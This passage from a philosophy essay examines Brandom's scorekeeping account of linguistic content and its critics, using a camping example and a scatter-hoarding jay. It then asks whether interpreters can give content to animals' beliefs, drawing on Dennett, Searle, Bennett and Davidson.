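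Claims affect the score through three relations. First, one claim can commit a speaker to another. Someone who believes that all the yachts in the harbour are sloops will take a woman who says that the *John B.* is in the harbour to be committed to the claim that it is a sloop, whether or not she knows it. Second, one claim can entitle a speaker to another without committing her to it. A red sky in the evening entitles a person to say that tomorrow will be fine, but does not commit her to saying so, since the barometer may be falling. Third, two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A man who promises to spend all tomorrow in his office and also to drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon is committed to both but entitled to neither.

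The score also has to connect with the world. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" when it sees something red may be as reliable as any human observer. But others can demand reasons for the observer's claim and use it as a reason for further claims. Brandom thinks her report needs both the reliable response and this role in reasoning to have content. In scorekeeping terms, to treat her as reliable is to take her reports as grounds for making the same claims oneself. Similarly, a competent agent responds reliably to a commitment to raise her arm by raising it.

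### A score sheet for two speakers

Ana and Ben are camping. Ben has read in a guidebook that no bears live in the area. He keeps a page for each of them, listing the claims that person is committed to. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, suggests putting a star next to each commitment the person is also entitled to.

| Move | Ana's page, as Ben keeps it | Ben's page, as he keeps it |
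|---|---|---|
| Nobody has spoken | (blank) | No bears live here ★ |
| Ana says that a bear is approaching | A bear is approaching ★; an animal is approaching ★ | No bears live here ★ |
| Ben objects that no bears live here, and asks for her reason | A bear is approaching; an animal is approaching | No bears live here ★ |
| Ana says that it is huge and furry and has just stood up on its hind legs | Something huge and furry has stood up ★; a bear is approaching ★; an animal is approaching ★ | No bears live here |
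| Ben gives up his claim and accepts hers | No change | A bear is approaching ★; an animal is approaching ★ |

When Ana speaks, Ben also writes down that an animal is approaching, because he takes this to follow from her claim. He stars both entries at first, since Brandom holds that a competent speaker's claims have authority by default. But Ben cannot repeat her claim on that authority, because it is incompatible with something he already accepts.

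He then challenges her. According to Brandom, speakers usually challenge a claim by asserting something incompatible with it to which they are at least equally entitled. If a bare "Why?" were always enough, anyone could remove everyone's entitlement to everything by repeatedly asking it. Ana loses both stars, because her only support for the claim about an animal was her claim about a bear. If she said only that she could hear growling, she might get back her star for "an animal is approaching" but not the one for "a bear is approaching". Her actual answer restores both, because Ben trusts her eyesight and thinks that her description supports her claim.

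Her claim now counts against his. The score does not settle how he should respond, and he could decide that the light had misled her. Brandom gives the example of a microbiologist who concludes from a patient's symptoms that the bacterium is *E. coli*, which is Gram-negative, and then sees the sample turn purple under a stain, which indicates that it is Gram-positive. She cannot be entitled to both conclusions, but she must investigate further to find out whether the symptoms, the stain or something else misled her. Ben decides that the guidebook is wrong. If a third camper asks how he knows about the bear, he can send her to Ana. If Ana had been unable to answer him, the penalty would have been that nobody could repeat the claim on her word.

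Brandom identifies the content of "a bear is approaching", roughly, with the difference that asserting it would make to any score. The content is a function that takes the score before the assertion and gives the score after it. Each scorekeeper works out this function using the inferences they accept, so Ana and Ben may keep different scores.

The sheet does not record why Ana made her claim. MacFarlane points out that a man who has said an apple is ripe can defend himself by saying that it is red and a Winesap, even if he never inferred its ripeness from those facts. Ana may have cried "bear" because of a nightmare and noticed the hind legs only when Ben asked, and the stars on the sheet would be the same. In scorekeeping as Brandom describes it, then, the scorekeeper judges whether a speaker has a good reason, but not whether she spoke for that reason. The jay's keeper wanted to explain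 why the bird dug, so she needs to know the reason it acted on.

### Why it takes more than one

To undertake a commitment is to license others to attribute it. Ana's claim also gives her authority, because others may repeat it and refer challengers to her, and responsibility, because she has to defend it. Her authority would mean little if nobody could require her to defend the claim.

If Ana alone assessed her claims, she would be committed to whatever she thought she was committed to, as with Wittgenstein's diarist and his "S". Brandom concludes that original intentionality belongs in the first place to communities rather than individuals. Ana's words have content only because she belongs to a practice in which others can hold her to them, though they need no interpreter outside the community. Brandom holds that anything that cannot take part in such a practice, such as an animal or a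 chess computer, has content only derivatively.

The step from assessment to a community is open to Blackburn's objection to Kripke. A castaway might keep score on what he said yesterday, withdraw some of it and demand reasons for the rest. Brandom can reply that the castaway is free to let himself off, whereas Ana cannot make Ben let her off. This difference explains why other people are useful critics, but it does not clearly show that a solitary critic is impossible.

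### How everyone could be wrong

If the community decided what its members were committed to, Brandom would face the objection that a whole community can be mistaken. Lauer illustrates the problem with John Haugeland's thought experiment about hominids without language who tend to imitate one another and discourage anyone who behaves differently. They will settle into uniform habits, which one might call norms. But it would make no sense to ask whether all of them were wrong about what their norms required, because the norms are just what they all enforce. That may be acceptable for greetings or folk dancing, but not for claims about bears, which a whole community can get wrong.

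In Brandom's account, each member of a community keeps two records of what every other member is committed to, and no authority or vote decides whose records are right. Suppose Ben believes that every bear in the district wears a radio collar, and Ana has never heard of the collars. When she says that a bear is approaching, he takes her to be committed to the claim that something with a radio collar is approaching. But he also has to remember that she would not say this herself, or he won't be able to predict what she will do. Brandom calls the record of what she acknowledges *de dicto*, and the record of what follows from her claim, given the facts as Ben sees them, *de re*.

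Everyone in the practice distinguishes what people take themselves to be committed to from what they are really committed to, but each person draws the line in a different place. Brandom says that the perspectives share "the structure, not the content" of this distinction. No one has a perspective that simply shows what people are really committed to.

This also leaves room for a mistake that nobody has noticed. Suppose every camper says a bear is approaching, when the only thing approaching is a man in a fur coat. None of their score sheets shows an error. But "a bear is approaching" and "everyone here thinks that a bear is approaching" affect the score differently, because the claim that only a man is approaching is incompatible with the first and compatible with the second. When he takes off the coat, the campers will say that they were all wrong, and they would reject the suggestion that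 he was a bear until they changed their minds.

A critic may reply that Brandom has explained only why the campers *treat* their claims as answering to more than their opinions. An outside observer would see that their attitudes differ, but nothing further for those attitudes to answer to. Lauer responds that the critic should keep score herself rather than merely watch. If she saw the man put on the coat, she can use her own concept of a bear to say that every camper is mistaken. Lauer compares the critic to a sceptic who refuses to accept that other people have minds without proof beyond anything they say or do.

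Lauer also argues that the critic has to imagine beings who consistently take themselves to be thinkers and are wrong, which he finds unintelligible. This argument is less convincing, because taking oneself to be a thinker is already having a thought, and the critic was asking whether the practice gives its members any thoughts. Lauer's main reply, that nobody can say what the campers mean without using her own concepts, seems right. But he grants that nobody can see the practice as conferring any particular content from outside it. The interpreter supplies the norms that make the content definite, so the account now depends on where her norms came from.

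### Which norm the assessors enforce

Brandom used gerrymandering against the view that norms are regularities, but the same objection applies to assessments, since they are behaviour too. Suppose that Ben has so far taken stars away from people who shouted "bear" at dogs, cows and men. His record fits a norm on which the word applies to bears, but also one on which it applies to bears until next March and to badgers after that. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) presses this objection. Brandom has to say which norm Ben is enforcing without tacitly relying on the content of Ben's attitudes, so he cannot say that Ben penalises people when he *thinks* that the animal isn't a bear. It seems that no amount of detail about Ben's behaviour or dispositions would settle which norm he is enforcing.

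The objection succeeds if Brandom means to build norms out of sanctions described in the terms of learning theory. According to Lauer, though, he treats that description as optional and holds that the practice is norms "all the way down". On this version, content depends on which assessments would be correct, not on which ones people make. The sceptic can no longer exploit the finite record of Ben's sanctions, but he can still ask what makes it correct for Ben to object, next April, to someone who calls a badger a bear. Brandom can answer only by mentioning further norms of the same kind. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, where Brandom argues for this starting point, one of the most unsatisfactory parts of the book.

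Scorekeeping still improves on observing behaviour. The jay's digging did not show whether the bird believed that there was food by the post or that there was a small nut-scented object there. Between speakers, these are different claims with different scores. Someone who says there is food there is committed to its being edible and must withdraw the claim if the object turns out to be a nut-scented wooden bead, but someone who says only that there is a small nut-scented object there need not. Scorekeeping can separate the two contents if the scorekeepers already have definite concepts of eating and of wood. It determines the content of some claims by their relations to others, but the sceptic's doubt applies to the whole network at once.

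MacFarlane raises a related difficulty about the commitments on the sheet. Commitment sounds like an obligation, but it is hard to say what someone committed to a claim is obliged to do. She cannot be obliged to assert everything that follows from the claim, because infinitely many claims do. Saying that she must defend it when challenged would explain commitment in terms of itself, because to defend a claim is to show that one is entitled to that commitment.

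MacFarlane suggests that a commitment is more like a strike in baseball than an obligation. Players understand a strike by knowing what earns one, how it affects the count and what the batter must do after three. He imagines scorekeepers who follow a rule book to write sentences in red and yellow columns, and who are allowed to penalise anyone with a sentence in the red column that is not also in the yellow. They would be playing Brandom's game under other names. The comparison makes the practice easier to understand, but it also suggests that the practice depends heavily on the rule book, in which somebody has already written that "bear" goes with "animal". MacFarlane concludes that unless Brandom can explain what it is to attribute a commitment using only plain permissions, such as permission to impose a sanction, he has given people who think that meaning depends on use no special reason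 to start from inference. Davidson, for example, also thinks that meaning depends on use, but he starts from truth.

### Whether content is normative at all

Brandom assumes that content is a matter of norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* distinguishes two versions of this view. Either words and thoughts have their contents because certain norms hold, or the norms hold because of those contents. Brandom needs the first version. Kripke's complaint that dispositions concern only what a speaker will do, not what she should do, relies on the second.

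Those who deny that norms follow from content accept that words apply correctly to some things and not to others. Hattiangadi calls this Correctness, and distinguishes it from Prescriptivity, the claim that speakers ought to do certain things because of what their words mean. Suppose Ana shouts "bear" at a sheepdog to frighten Ben. She may have wronged him, but morality can explain that, and her trick works only because the word keeps its usual meaning. *On Semantic Correctness and Semantic Prescriptions* reports Hattiangadi's argument that any "ought" derived from correctness depends on the speaker's wanting to tell the truth or to communicate. In 1989 Boghossian explained the normativity of meaning as the fact that words have conditions of correct use, but he later came to a view similar to Hattiangadi's. Ginsborg (2020), in *Going on as one ought*, quotes him as writing that there is "nothing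 obviously normative about the notion of a truth condition".

Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Against Content Normativity*, extend the argument from words to thoughts. They accept that a belief has correctness conditions, but deny that anything normative follows from this, and they argue that adding norms of belief does not help. They also pose a dilemma for the claim that norms come first. If thinkers have contentful states because they follow rules, then either following those rules requires further rules, which leads to a regress, or saying that thinkers follow them only labels what they do anyway.

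These objections resemble the two arguments Brandom began with. He thinks implicit norms escape both, because a practice of assessment is more than a regularity and does not depend on stated rules. The label would not be idle if assessing people affected what happened next, as it does in Ana's case. But what happened next is more behaviour, and behaviour fits many norms. His best reply is that he never set out to explain norms in other terms. That answers the charge that he failed to do so, but it doesn't give someone who doubts the notion of a norm the support they would want.

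Defenders of normativity have also replied to the case about words. *Normativity and correctness* objects that Hattiangadi confuses using a word correctly with applying it truthfully. Ana's lie about the sheepdog is false, but she uses "bear" correctly. She would have misused the word if she had sincerely called the tent a bear and explained that bears are things one sleeps in. On this view, which draws on Baker and Hacker, the accepted explanations of what words mean serve as rules. They bind speakers whatever they want, because following them is part of speaking the language. The distinction is sound, but it is less clear that the rules bind unconditionally, since the rules of chess also define what counts as playing, and nobody has to play. *Meaning is Normative* (2012) argues that Hattiangadi cannot accept Correctness so easily, and one branch of its argument is that Correctness already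 presupposes Prescriptivity. She can answer that people call a measurement correct without telling anybody what to do.

Ginsborg thinks much of the dispute has missed what Kripke had in mind. His speaker wants to know whether "125" fits what she meant by "plus" in the past, and what could justify her confidence that it does. She is asking how she ought to go on from her earlier uses. A liar has to settle this question too, since she needs to know what her words mean in order to deceive anyone with them. So on this reading, the point about wanting to tell the truth does not refute Kripke's thesis. Glüer and Wikforss could still reply that an answer can fit a speaker's earlier use without the speaker being obliged to give it.

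If the critics are right, defenders of social practice cannot dismiss a theory of content merely because it describes what creatures do and not what they ought to do, and Brandom's claim that norms of scorekeeping determine content is false, even if he describes conversation well. But the critics' arguments do not show that dispositions determine content, and Glüer and Wikforss themselves say that theirs do not support naturalism about content. The sceptic's other two objections, that dispositions are finite and that they include dispositions to make mistakes, require only the distinction between correct and incorrect, which Hattiangadi accepts. A theory of content must still explain what makes "bear" true of bears and false of men in fur coats. The way speakers correct and rely on one another might be part of the explanation, even if the explanation involves no "ought", but a defender of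 that view would have to show why it explains content better than a creature's evolutionary history or learning does.

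## Whether speakers can give content to a creature that cannot take part

On Brandom's account, Ana and Ben give each other's claims content by holding one another to them. The jay makes no claims and holds nobody to theirs, so he thinks any content its beliefs have must come from people who interpret the bird. He draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance to extend the practice beyond its members.

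Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as rational. An observer works out what it ought to want, and what it ought to believe given where it is and what it has perceived. She then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Someone who leaves her queen undefended against a chess computer can expect the computer to take it, even if she knows nothing about the program. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer, and that being a believer involves nothing more.

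This is a form of interpretivism, and interpretivists disagree about what makes an interpretation correct. Dennett judges an interpretation by whether it predicts successfully. Beisecker (2017), in *Whither Normativity?*, discusses Bruno Mölder's version, on which a creature has a belief if that belief is "canonically ascribable" to it. Mölder allows that a creature can have beliefs even if it falls well short of the standards of rationality that interpreters apply to it. Beisecker thinks Mölder gives too little weight to the fact that these standards govern what interpreters ought to ascribe.

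In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom separates simple intentional systems, which people can interpret, from systems that also interpret others. Jays and chess computers are simple systems. Interpreting a jay means taking it to believe something, which is itself an attitude with content. Brandom calls the jay's content derivative because it depends on the attitudes of its interpreters, whose own content does not depend on the jay.

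The content that speakers give such a creature need not be derivative in the way a signal's content is. In 1775, American rebels agreed that one lantern in a Boston church tower would mean that British troops were leaving by land, and two that they were leaving by water. If the rebels had agreed on the reverse, the lanterns would have meant the opposite. The jay's keeper can't simply decide that the bird believes there is a cat by the post, because a jay that believed this would stay away from the post. Her ascriptions have to fit what the bird has perceived and what it does.

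These limits raise a difficulty for the idea that she gives the bird's state its content. If they leave only one content she could correctly ascribe, the bird and its surroundings seem to have fixed that content without her. If they leave several, her choice may fix the content, or it may remain indeterminate.

Brandom's later work credits animals with a little more. *Between Saying and Doing* (2008) distinguishes practical intentionality, found in any process guided by feedback, from discursive intentionality, which involves making claims and giving reasons. A jay landing on a swaying branch adjusts its approach as the branch moves, and each adjustment depends on the result of the last. Nobody has to interpret the bird for it to do this. The same is true of a thermostat, but in *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing* (2026), Brandom says that cats share with people the capacity to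 be aware, in the sense of being awake, whereas thermostats and land mines merely respond reliably to differences in their surroundings.

Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the brutes*, thinks that Brandom regards even the practical kind of content animals have as derivative, though it would be natural to conclude that it is original. He also calls the phrase "discursive intentionality" a Trojan horse, because it suggests the intentionality of those who can talk about their beliefs, while Brandom uses it for that of everyone who has beliefs. Brandom thinks the two groups are the same, but Griffin replies that Brandom has to show this.

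Feedback does not determine content by itself. An old thermostat keeps the air at 20 degrees by keeping its metal strip at a certain curve. If someone holds a candle under the strip, the boiler stays off while the room gets cold. The owner will say that the thermostat has made a mistake about the room, but it has regulated the curve of the strip correctly. The feedback is the same whether we describe the thermostat as regulating the room's temperature or the strip's curve.

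### Brain states and intrinsic content

Cash (2009), in *Normativity Is The Mother Of Intention*, argues from Wittgenstein that nothing is objectively a representation with content, but that social practices can constitute some brain states as representations. Suppose a neuroscientist finds cells that fire whenever the jay flies back to the post, and calls them its memory of the nut. On his view, those cells do not have content on their own.

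Cash's doctoral thesis, *Intentionality in Action* (2000), describes how this might work. He holds that content belongs primarily to actions, which have it because they count as moves in a practice governed by norms. Brain states have it only derivatively, because of the actions they make possible. The practice of giving reasons lets people attribute an intention to someone, and it commits her to acting in certain ways if she recognises that the attribution is appropriate. If a woman agrees that she intends to come to dinner, her host can complain when she stays at home.

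Cash defends his view against the charge that it excludes animals and infants, but his defence applies only partly to the jay. The practice of ascribing reasons may allow the keepers to attribute a belief to the bird, but the bird can't recognise the attribution and so takes on no commitment. Cash is probably right that nobody could tell from the bird's cells alone that they were about a nut. But the cells' connections with nuts and digging might give them that content, in which case the keepers would not be needed.

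John Searle thinks that borrowed content of this kind is not enough for a mind. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares the claims that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty, and that a French sentence means "I am very thirsty". His own thirst is intrinsic, because he has it whatever anyone says. The sentence's meaning is real but derives from French speakers, and the lawn only behaves as if it were thirsty. Searle believes that dogs have intrinsic mental states, caused by processes in their brains, and that computers do not. He argues that if treating something as a believer were enough to give it a mind, everything would have one, since people can treat a stream running downhill as trying to reach the sea.

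Dennett can reply that nobody predicts a stream better by attributing beliefs to it. Still, Searle is right that a jay's hunger doesn't seem to depend on its keeper. But he does not explain what makes a state of the jay's brain about food rather than small nut-scented objects. Saying that the brain causes the content does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who would ask which content it has caused.

Dennett denies that even people have intrinsic content and thinks they derive theirs from natural selection. He admits that it is embarrassing to derive it from genes, which only behave as if they had purposes. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds four claims in his writing: humans lack original intentionality, they have only the derived kind, the two kinds do not differ, and nothing has original intentionality. These claims are hard to reconcile, since people can't have only the derived kind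 if it is no different from the original. The article argues that Dennett establishes none of them for thoughts. It adds that if thoughts derived their content from language, language would have content not derived from anything else.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that attacks on intrinsic content conflate two ideas. The first is that an animal's beliefs depend on its relations to its surroundings, so nobody could discover them by studying the animal alone. The second is that its beliefs get their content from something else that has, or nearly has, beliefs and purposes. Bennett accepts the first idea and sees no need for the second. This leaves room for a view that both Searle and Dennett's followers tend to overlook. The jay's belief could be about food because of how the bird deals with nuts and soil, and it would deal with them in the same way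 if there were no keepers.

### When talk of beliefs is earned

According to Dennett, people can say that a thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65°F, wanted it at 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. Bennett asks why anyone should say so when a physical explanation is available. Physical explanations rest on principles that apply more widely and can be made more precise, so explanations by belief need some other advantage.

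Bennett argues that speakers can bring out a pattern that a physical explanation would miss. He calls this the unity condition. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and then bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, and describing what the creature believes adds nothing. A jay, by contrast, may dig at a remembered spot, turn over leaves, or follow another bird. No single smell or sight triggers all of these behaviors, and the movements themselves have little in common. But on each occasion the bird can do something that will get it food, and it does something of that sort. An observer needs the idea of getting food to describe this pattern, and Bennett thinks this entitles her to use that idea in saying what the bird wants and believes.

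So far, this describes a bird that never makes mistakes. Bennett allows for error by comparing each situation with others that the animal would perceive as similar and in which food really is available. The animal does what would probably get it food in one of those situations. After a mouse has taken the nut, the ground by the post still looks to the jay like ground with a nut in it. So the jay digs, and an observer can say that it falsely believes there is food there.

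The same method helps to decide between contents. A monkey gives a warning cry and its companions climb a tree. It may have wanted them to believe that a leopard was near, or it may only have wanted them to climb. Bennett says that to support the more elaborate ascription, observers need occasions when the monkey's behaviour is likely to make the others do something else that suits the presence of a leopard, instead of climbing.

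Bennett also discusses an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes catches a piece of bark blown past by the wind. It might think every time that it is getting a fly, and sometimes be wrong, or it might think only that it is getting something small and dark, and always be right. Bennett suggests looking at what else it does with flies and bark. If it also catches flies in other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it is after flies and was mistaken about the bark. Similarly, a jay that looks for nuts in many ways and leaves wooden beads alone is probably after food, and was probably mistaken when it dug up the bead that smelled of nut, though the single episode by the post could not show this.

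The unity condition can be met to different degrees, but thermostats do not meet it at all. They fail because their behaviour is too simple, not because people made them, so a more complicated machine could pass. Bennett says that an observer has reason to describe the pattern in terms of belief only if it is relevant to her interests. But her interests decide only whether she uses the description, and the bird would behave in that way even if nobody cared.

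Beisecker proposes a different test, based on norms. He says that people withhold full mentality from simple artefacts and organisms because these show no sign of acknowledging the standards that people apply to them. At a minimum, he requires a creature to adjust its responses after repeated failures. A jay that stops digging by the post after digging up three beads would meet this requirement, but a thermostat would not, because it would keep responding to the candle indefinitely.

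### Davidson and the dog at the oak

Davidson was also an interpretivist, but he denied that animals have beliefs. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discussed a story from a lecture Norman Malcolm gave ten years earlier. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak tree, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog does not see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching say that it thinks the cat went up the oak.

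Malcolm thought people were right to say that a dog thinks a cat went up an oak. He also thought that grasping a proposition takes language, and so, as Griffin reports, he held that dogs think but have no thoughts. Davidson did not accept this compromise. He asked whether, if the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden, the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. A person might believe one without the other, but it is hard to see what would make this true of the dog.

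Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out the argument that Davidson builds on such cases. Its first premise is that every belief, desire or intention requires a background of beliefs. To believe that a cat is up a tree, a creature must have many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and can burn. Davidson had no fixed list in mind, but he thought that without enough such beliefs nothing would make the creature's belief a belief about a tree, and that it would take very complex behaviour to show that the creature had them. He did not claim that this alone rules out beliefs in a creature that cannot speak.

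Davidson's next premise is that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief. He supports it with the example of surprise. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. According to Davidson, to be surprised the man must see that his belief was false, and this requires the idea that a belief can differ from how things are.

The last premise is that having this concept requires language. Davidson's reason is that people get the idea of how things are, as opposed to how someone takes them to be, by communicating with others about a shared world. He compares this to triangulation. A surveyor can locate a distant point from the length of a baseline and the angles at its two ends. Similarly, two creatures that respond to the same thing and to each other's responses can together locate that thing.

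Davidson later gave triangulation a larger role. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, in his view, the most basic beliefs are about the objects and events that cause them. But any belief has many causes. Before the dog barked, a cat ran, light bounced off its fur, and cells fired in the dog's eyes. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* says that a process involving an interpreter and a subject determines which cause is the content. If a person and a dog both turn towards the cat and react to each other, the cat is the cause their responses have in common. Davidson did not think such reactions were enough for belief unless the creatures could also talk to each other.

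The argument about trees does not show that the dog has no belief. The dog probably lacks our concept of a tree, and if so, "the cat went up the oak" describes its belief loosely. Griffin points out that there are many concepts of a bone, and that a specific belief need not be precise. Someone can believe that many people came to a meeting without having any belief about how many. An observer can also say of the oak that the dog believes the cat is up there, using "oak" to identify the tree rather than to describe how the dog thinks of it. Ben uses his *de re* records of Ana's commitments in much the same way.

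A more serious objection to the example of surprise is that an observer can explain the dog's behavior without giving it beliefs about its own beliefs. A dog that finds no cat in the branches may stop barking and search elsewhere. To explain this, the observer only has to say that its beliefs have changed. Davidson could reply that the dog is startled and not surprised, since it has no idea of having been wrong. He may be right about that, but a belief can be mistaken even if the believer has no notion of a mistake. The jay's belief was false when the mouse took the nut, whether or not the jay could have understood this. Griffin says that John Bishop demolished Davidson's argument in a 1980 article, and the criticism seems justified, at least on this premise.

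Triangulation also solves only part of the original problem. Two dogs that bark at a cat, and react to each other's barking, are both responding to a cat, to a cat-shaped thing, and to something that smells of cat, so their lines of response cross at all three. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* asks more generally of Davidson's argument whether adding a second individual can help if a solitary one cannot have thoughts with content. A companion helps to exclude causes inside the first creature's head, but a companion with similar senses will not help to choose between "food" and "small nut-scented object". Davidson could say that language makes the difference, but then language would have to supply the content that triangulation was meant to explain.

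Griffin also mentions Robert Kirk, who in 1967 imagined a species of ingenious engineers that had neither language nor society. Suppose one of them built a bridge, saw it sag, and strengthened the sagging part. On Davidson's view, it believed nothing about the bridge. Kirk's example makes that view hard to accept, but doesn't prove it wrong, since Davidson could deny that such creatures are possible.

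Davidson denied that dogs have beliefs, but he did not want people to stop ascribing beliefs to them. He said that we have no better way to explain what a dog does, and that an observer who did not know how a heat-seeking missile worked might explain its movements in the same way. So he did not think that a creature has beliefs just because outsiders find it useful to ascribe them. Brandom's position is between Davidson's and Dennett's. According to Laurier, in *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation*, Brandom agrees with Davidson that conceptual thought arises only where people interpret one another, but does not require a thinker to have the concept of a concept.

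### From ascribing a state to being in it

Griffin accuses Brandom of repeatedly treating the conditions for ascribing a state, or making sense of it, as conditions for being in that state. These conditions are different. Only someone with the concept of magnesium can say that a plant lacks magnesium, but plants could lack it before anyone had the concept. Likewise, only a speaker can say that the jay believes there is food by the post, but concluding that the jay needs a speaker in order to believe this requires a further premise.

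Interpretivists hold that the conditions for correctly ascribing a belief are also the conditions for having it. If they are right, inferring the second from the first is not a mistake. Griffin suspects that Brandom tacitly relies on such a view, which Griffin calls "undisclosed antirealist tendencies". Brandom would then be taking a philosophical position rather than making a simple slip, but he would need to argue for it. His account of scorekeeping concerns claims, which people make in order to give and ask for reasons. Applying it to the jay's belief assumes that beliefs get their content in the same way as claims.

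The charge is strongest against Brandom's claim that content requires language. Griffin agrees that practices of giving and asking for reasons are sufficient to give states content, but he denies that they are necessary. He complains that Brandom sometimes acknowledges this gap between sufficiency and necessity without closing it. He thinks Brandom could drop the requirement of language and still hold that content is a role in inference. Griffin says that very experienced hunters often can't explain what they are doing, so being skilled at something differs from being skilled at giving reasons for it. A dog hunting a rabbit may draw conclusions about where the rabbit is, and Griffin doubts that the dog would have to master contraposition or words like "all" to believe that the rabbit is in a certain place.

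This proposal would give the dog's state content without ascribers. But what the dog does after the rabbit disappears could fit many patterns of inference, just as the pupil's answers fitted many rules. Griffin makes a good case that Brandom fails to show that animals need speakers for their states to have content, but Griffin still has to explain why the dog's conclusion is about a rabbit in particular.

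Defenders of social practice could also make a weaker claim. Lionel Shapiro, writing about *Making It Explicit*, describes a theory on which correct practice bears on what ascriptions of meaning can authorise people to do, but does not constitute the facts those ascriptions state. If we extend this to belief, a keeper who says that the jay believes there is food by the post authorises her colleague to expect the bird there in the afternoon. Her remark has a use, and other keepers can criticise it. The theory avoids Griffin's charge, but it does not let the keepers' practice fix what the bird believes.

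### Two groups watching one jay

Suppose two groups of people take turns watching the jay. The food group says it buries and recovers food. The scent group says it buries and recovers small nut-scented objects and takes a chance that they are edible. Both groups think the bird wants to eat.

| What the jay does | The food group's explanation | The scent group's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It returns to the post and digs | It believes there is food there | It believes there is a small nut-scented object there, and hopes to eat it |
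| It digs up a scented bead, hammers it and drops it | It finds that its belief was false | Its belief was true, but its hope has come to nothing |
| After several beads, it digs by the post less often | It has become less sure that there is food there | It has come to expect less from nut-scented objects by the post |

Suppose the groups keep making the same predictions, however long they watch. Bennett's advice to look at the rest of the bird's behaviour will not distinguish between them, because the scent group agrees that the bird is after food. The groups disagree about whether any of the bird's states was mistaken when it dug up the bead and, if so, which one.

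One view is that content is relative to the group that ascribes it. A sleeping passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and both descriptions are equally correct. Similarly, the jay would believe one thing relative to the food group and another relative to the scent group. Ascription would then have the power to fix content, since only the groups' practices would account for the difference.

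It follows that if the food group handed the aviary over to the scent group one night, what the bird counts as believing would change while it slept. This alone does not refute the verdict, since a woman can become a widow in her sleep if her husband dies a thousand miles away. But the keeper cited the belief to explain the digging. If the jay digs in the same way whichever content its belief has, the difference between the contents does not help explain why it digs.

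The relative verdict suits some machines better. Dennett describes a vending machine that accepts American quarters and also Panamanian quarter-balboas. The Panamanian coin counts as a slug in the United States, but the American coin does once the machine moves to Panama. Dennett thinks the owners' wishes determine which coin is the slug. Bennett objects that the machine is too simple to tell us about animals, because we lose nothing by saying it never makes errors. The owners, unlike the machine, need to know which coins they can spend. The jay, by contrast, goes hungry if it fills its stores with beads, whatever its keepers think of them.

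Another verdict is that the bird's belief is only as definite as what the two groups agree on. Both groups hold that its state is about the spot by the post, that it came from burying something there, and that it leads the bird to dig when hungry. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the belief is about food. Bennett and Dennett both favour a verdict of this kind. If no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes, they think we should not insist that one must be right and we just can't find out which.

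Davidson compared ascribing beliefs to measuring temperature. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both readings are correct. If yesterday was 10 degrees Celsius, someone using that scale may say that today is twice as hot. But yesterday was 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 68 is not twice 50, so "twice as hot" comes from the scale and not from the weather. On the shared verdict, "its belief about the bead was false" would likewise come from the food group's way of describing the bird.

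People who ascribe beliefs to a jay decide what the word "belief" applies to, as they decide on a unit of length, but they do not decide the content of the jay's belief or what the jay will do when it is hungry.

An interpretivist might try to restore some of the practice's role in fixing content by appealing to simplicity. The food group explains the digging with one belief and one desire, while the scent group has to add a hope. If correct interpretations have to be as simple as possible, the food group's is the correct one. But the scent group might have a single short word for small nut-scented objects, and only a long phrase for the things that jays can digest. Its description might then be no less simple by its own standards. The interpretivist has to either choose between the standards by appealing to something about the jay, or return to the verdict that content is relative to the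 group.

The remaining verdict is that the jay's belief has one of the two contents and that one group has missed it. This is possible because two groups can predict behaviour equally well without having all the evidence. A neuroscientist might find that the bird's brain registers which buried things are edible separately from how they smell, and that registering them as edible sends the bird to the post. A biologist might argue that past jays left descendants because digging fed them, whatever the objects smelled like. Bennett's principle excludes only a difference that no evidence could reveal. He also allows appeals to evolution, like the biologist's, as one way to decide such cases, but denies that ascribing beliefs always requires one.

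If some fact of this sort settles the content, the group that ascribes the right content has identified it. If none does, the shared verdict seems the most reasonable, since it goes no further than the jay's behaviour supports. The groups could fix the content by ascribing it only under the relative verdict, which disconnects the content from what the jay does.

The case would be different if the groups were watching Ana. They could tell her that she had been looking for food, or for something that smelled of nuts, and she could accept one description and reject the other. Accepting a description would commit her to further claims and might change how she acted. The keepers can say the same things in front of the jay, but it will not accept or reject either description.

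## Where the ascribers' own content comes from, and what animals show

Ana can dispute what people say about her because she already takes part in giving and asking for reasons, as do the keepers who interpret the jay. But all of them were once infants who could not do this. If content comes only from taking part in such a practice, an infant has no states with content, and it is hard to see how she could ever join in. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, raise this problem for philosophers who, like Brandom, derive content from social practice. Satne, in *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*, gives the premises, which lead to a circle:

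1. Creatures come to have states with content by cooperating and taking part in social practices.
2. Taking part in a social practice, and mastering it, requires intelligence.
3. Intelligence requires intentionality, meaning that some of a creature's states are directed at things.
4. Intentionality requires content.
5. So a creature must already have states with content before it can take part in the practices that are supposed to provide them.

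Danón (2018), in *Neo-Pragmatism, Primitive Intentionality and Animal Minds*, illustrates the second step with a game of football. To join in, a newcomer has to see who is playing and which object is the ball, recognise that the others intend to play, and intend to play herself. These states seem to have content, since she could mistake a rolled-up jacket for the ball. Similarly, Ben has to recognise that Ana has made a claim before he can keep score on her.

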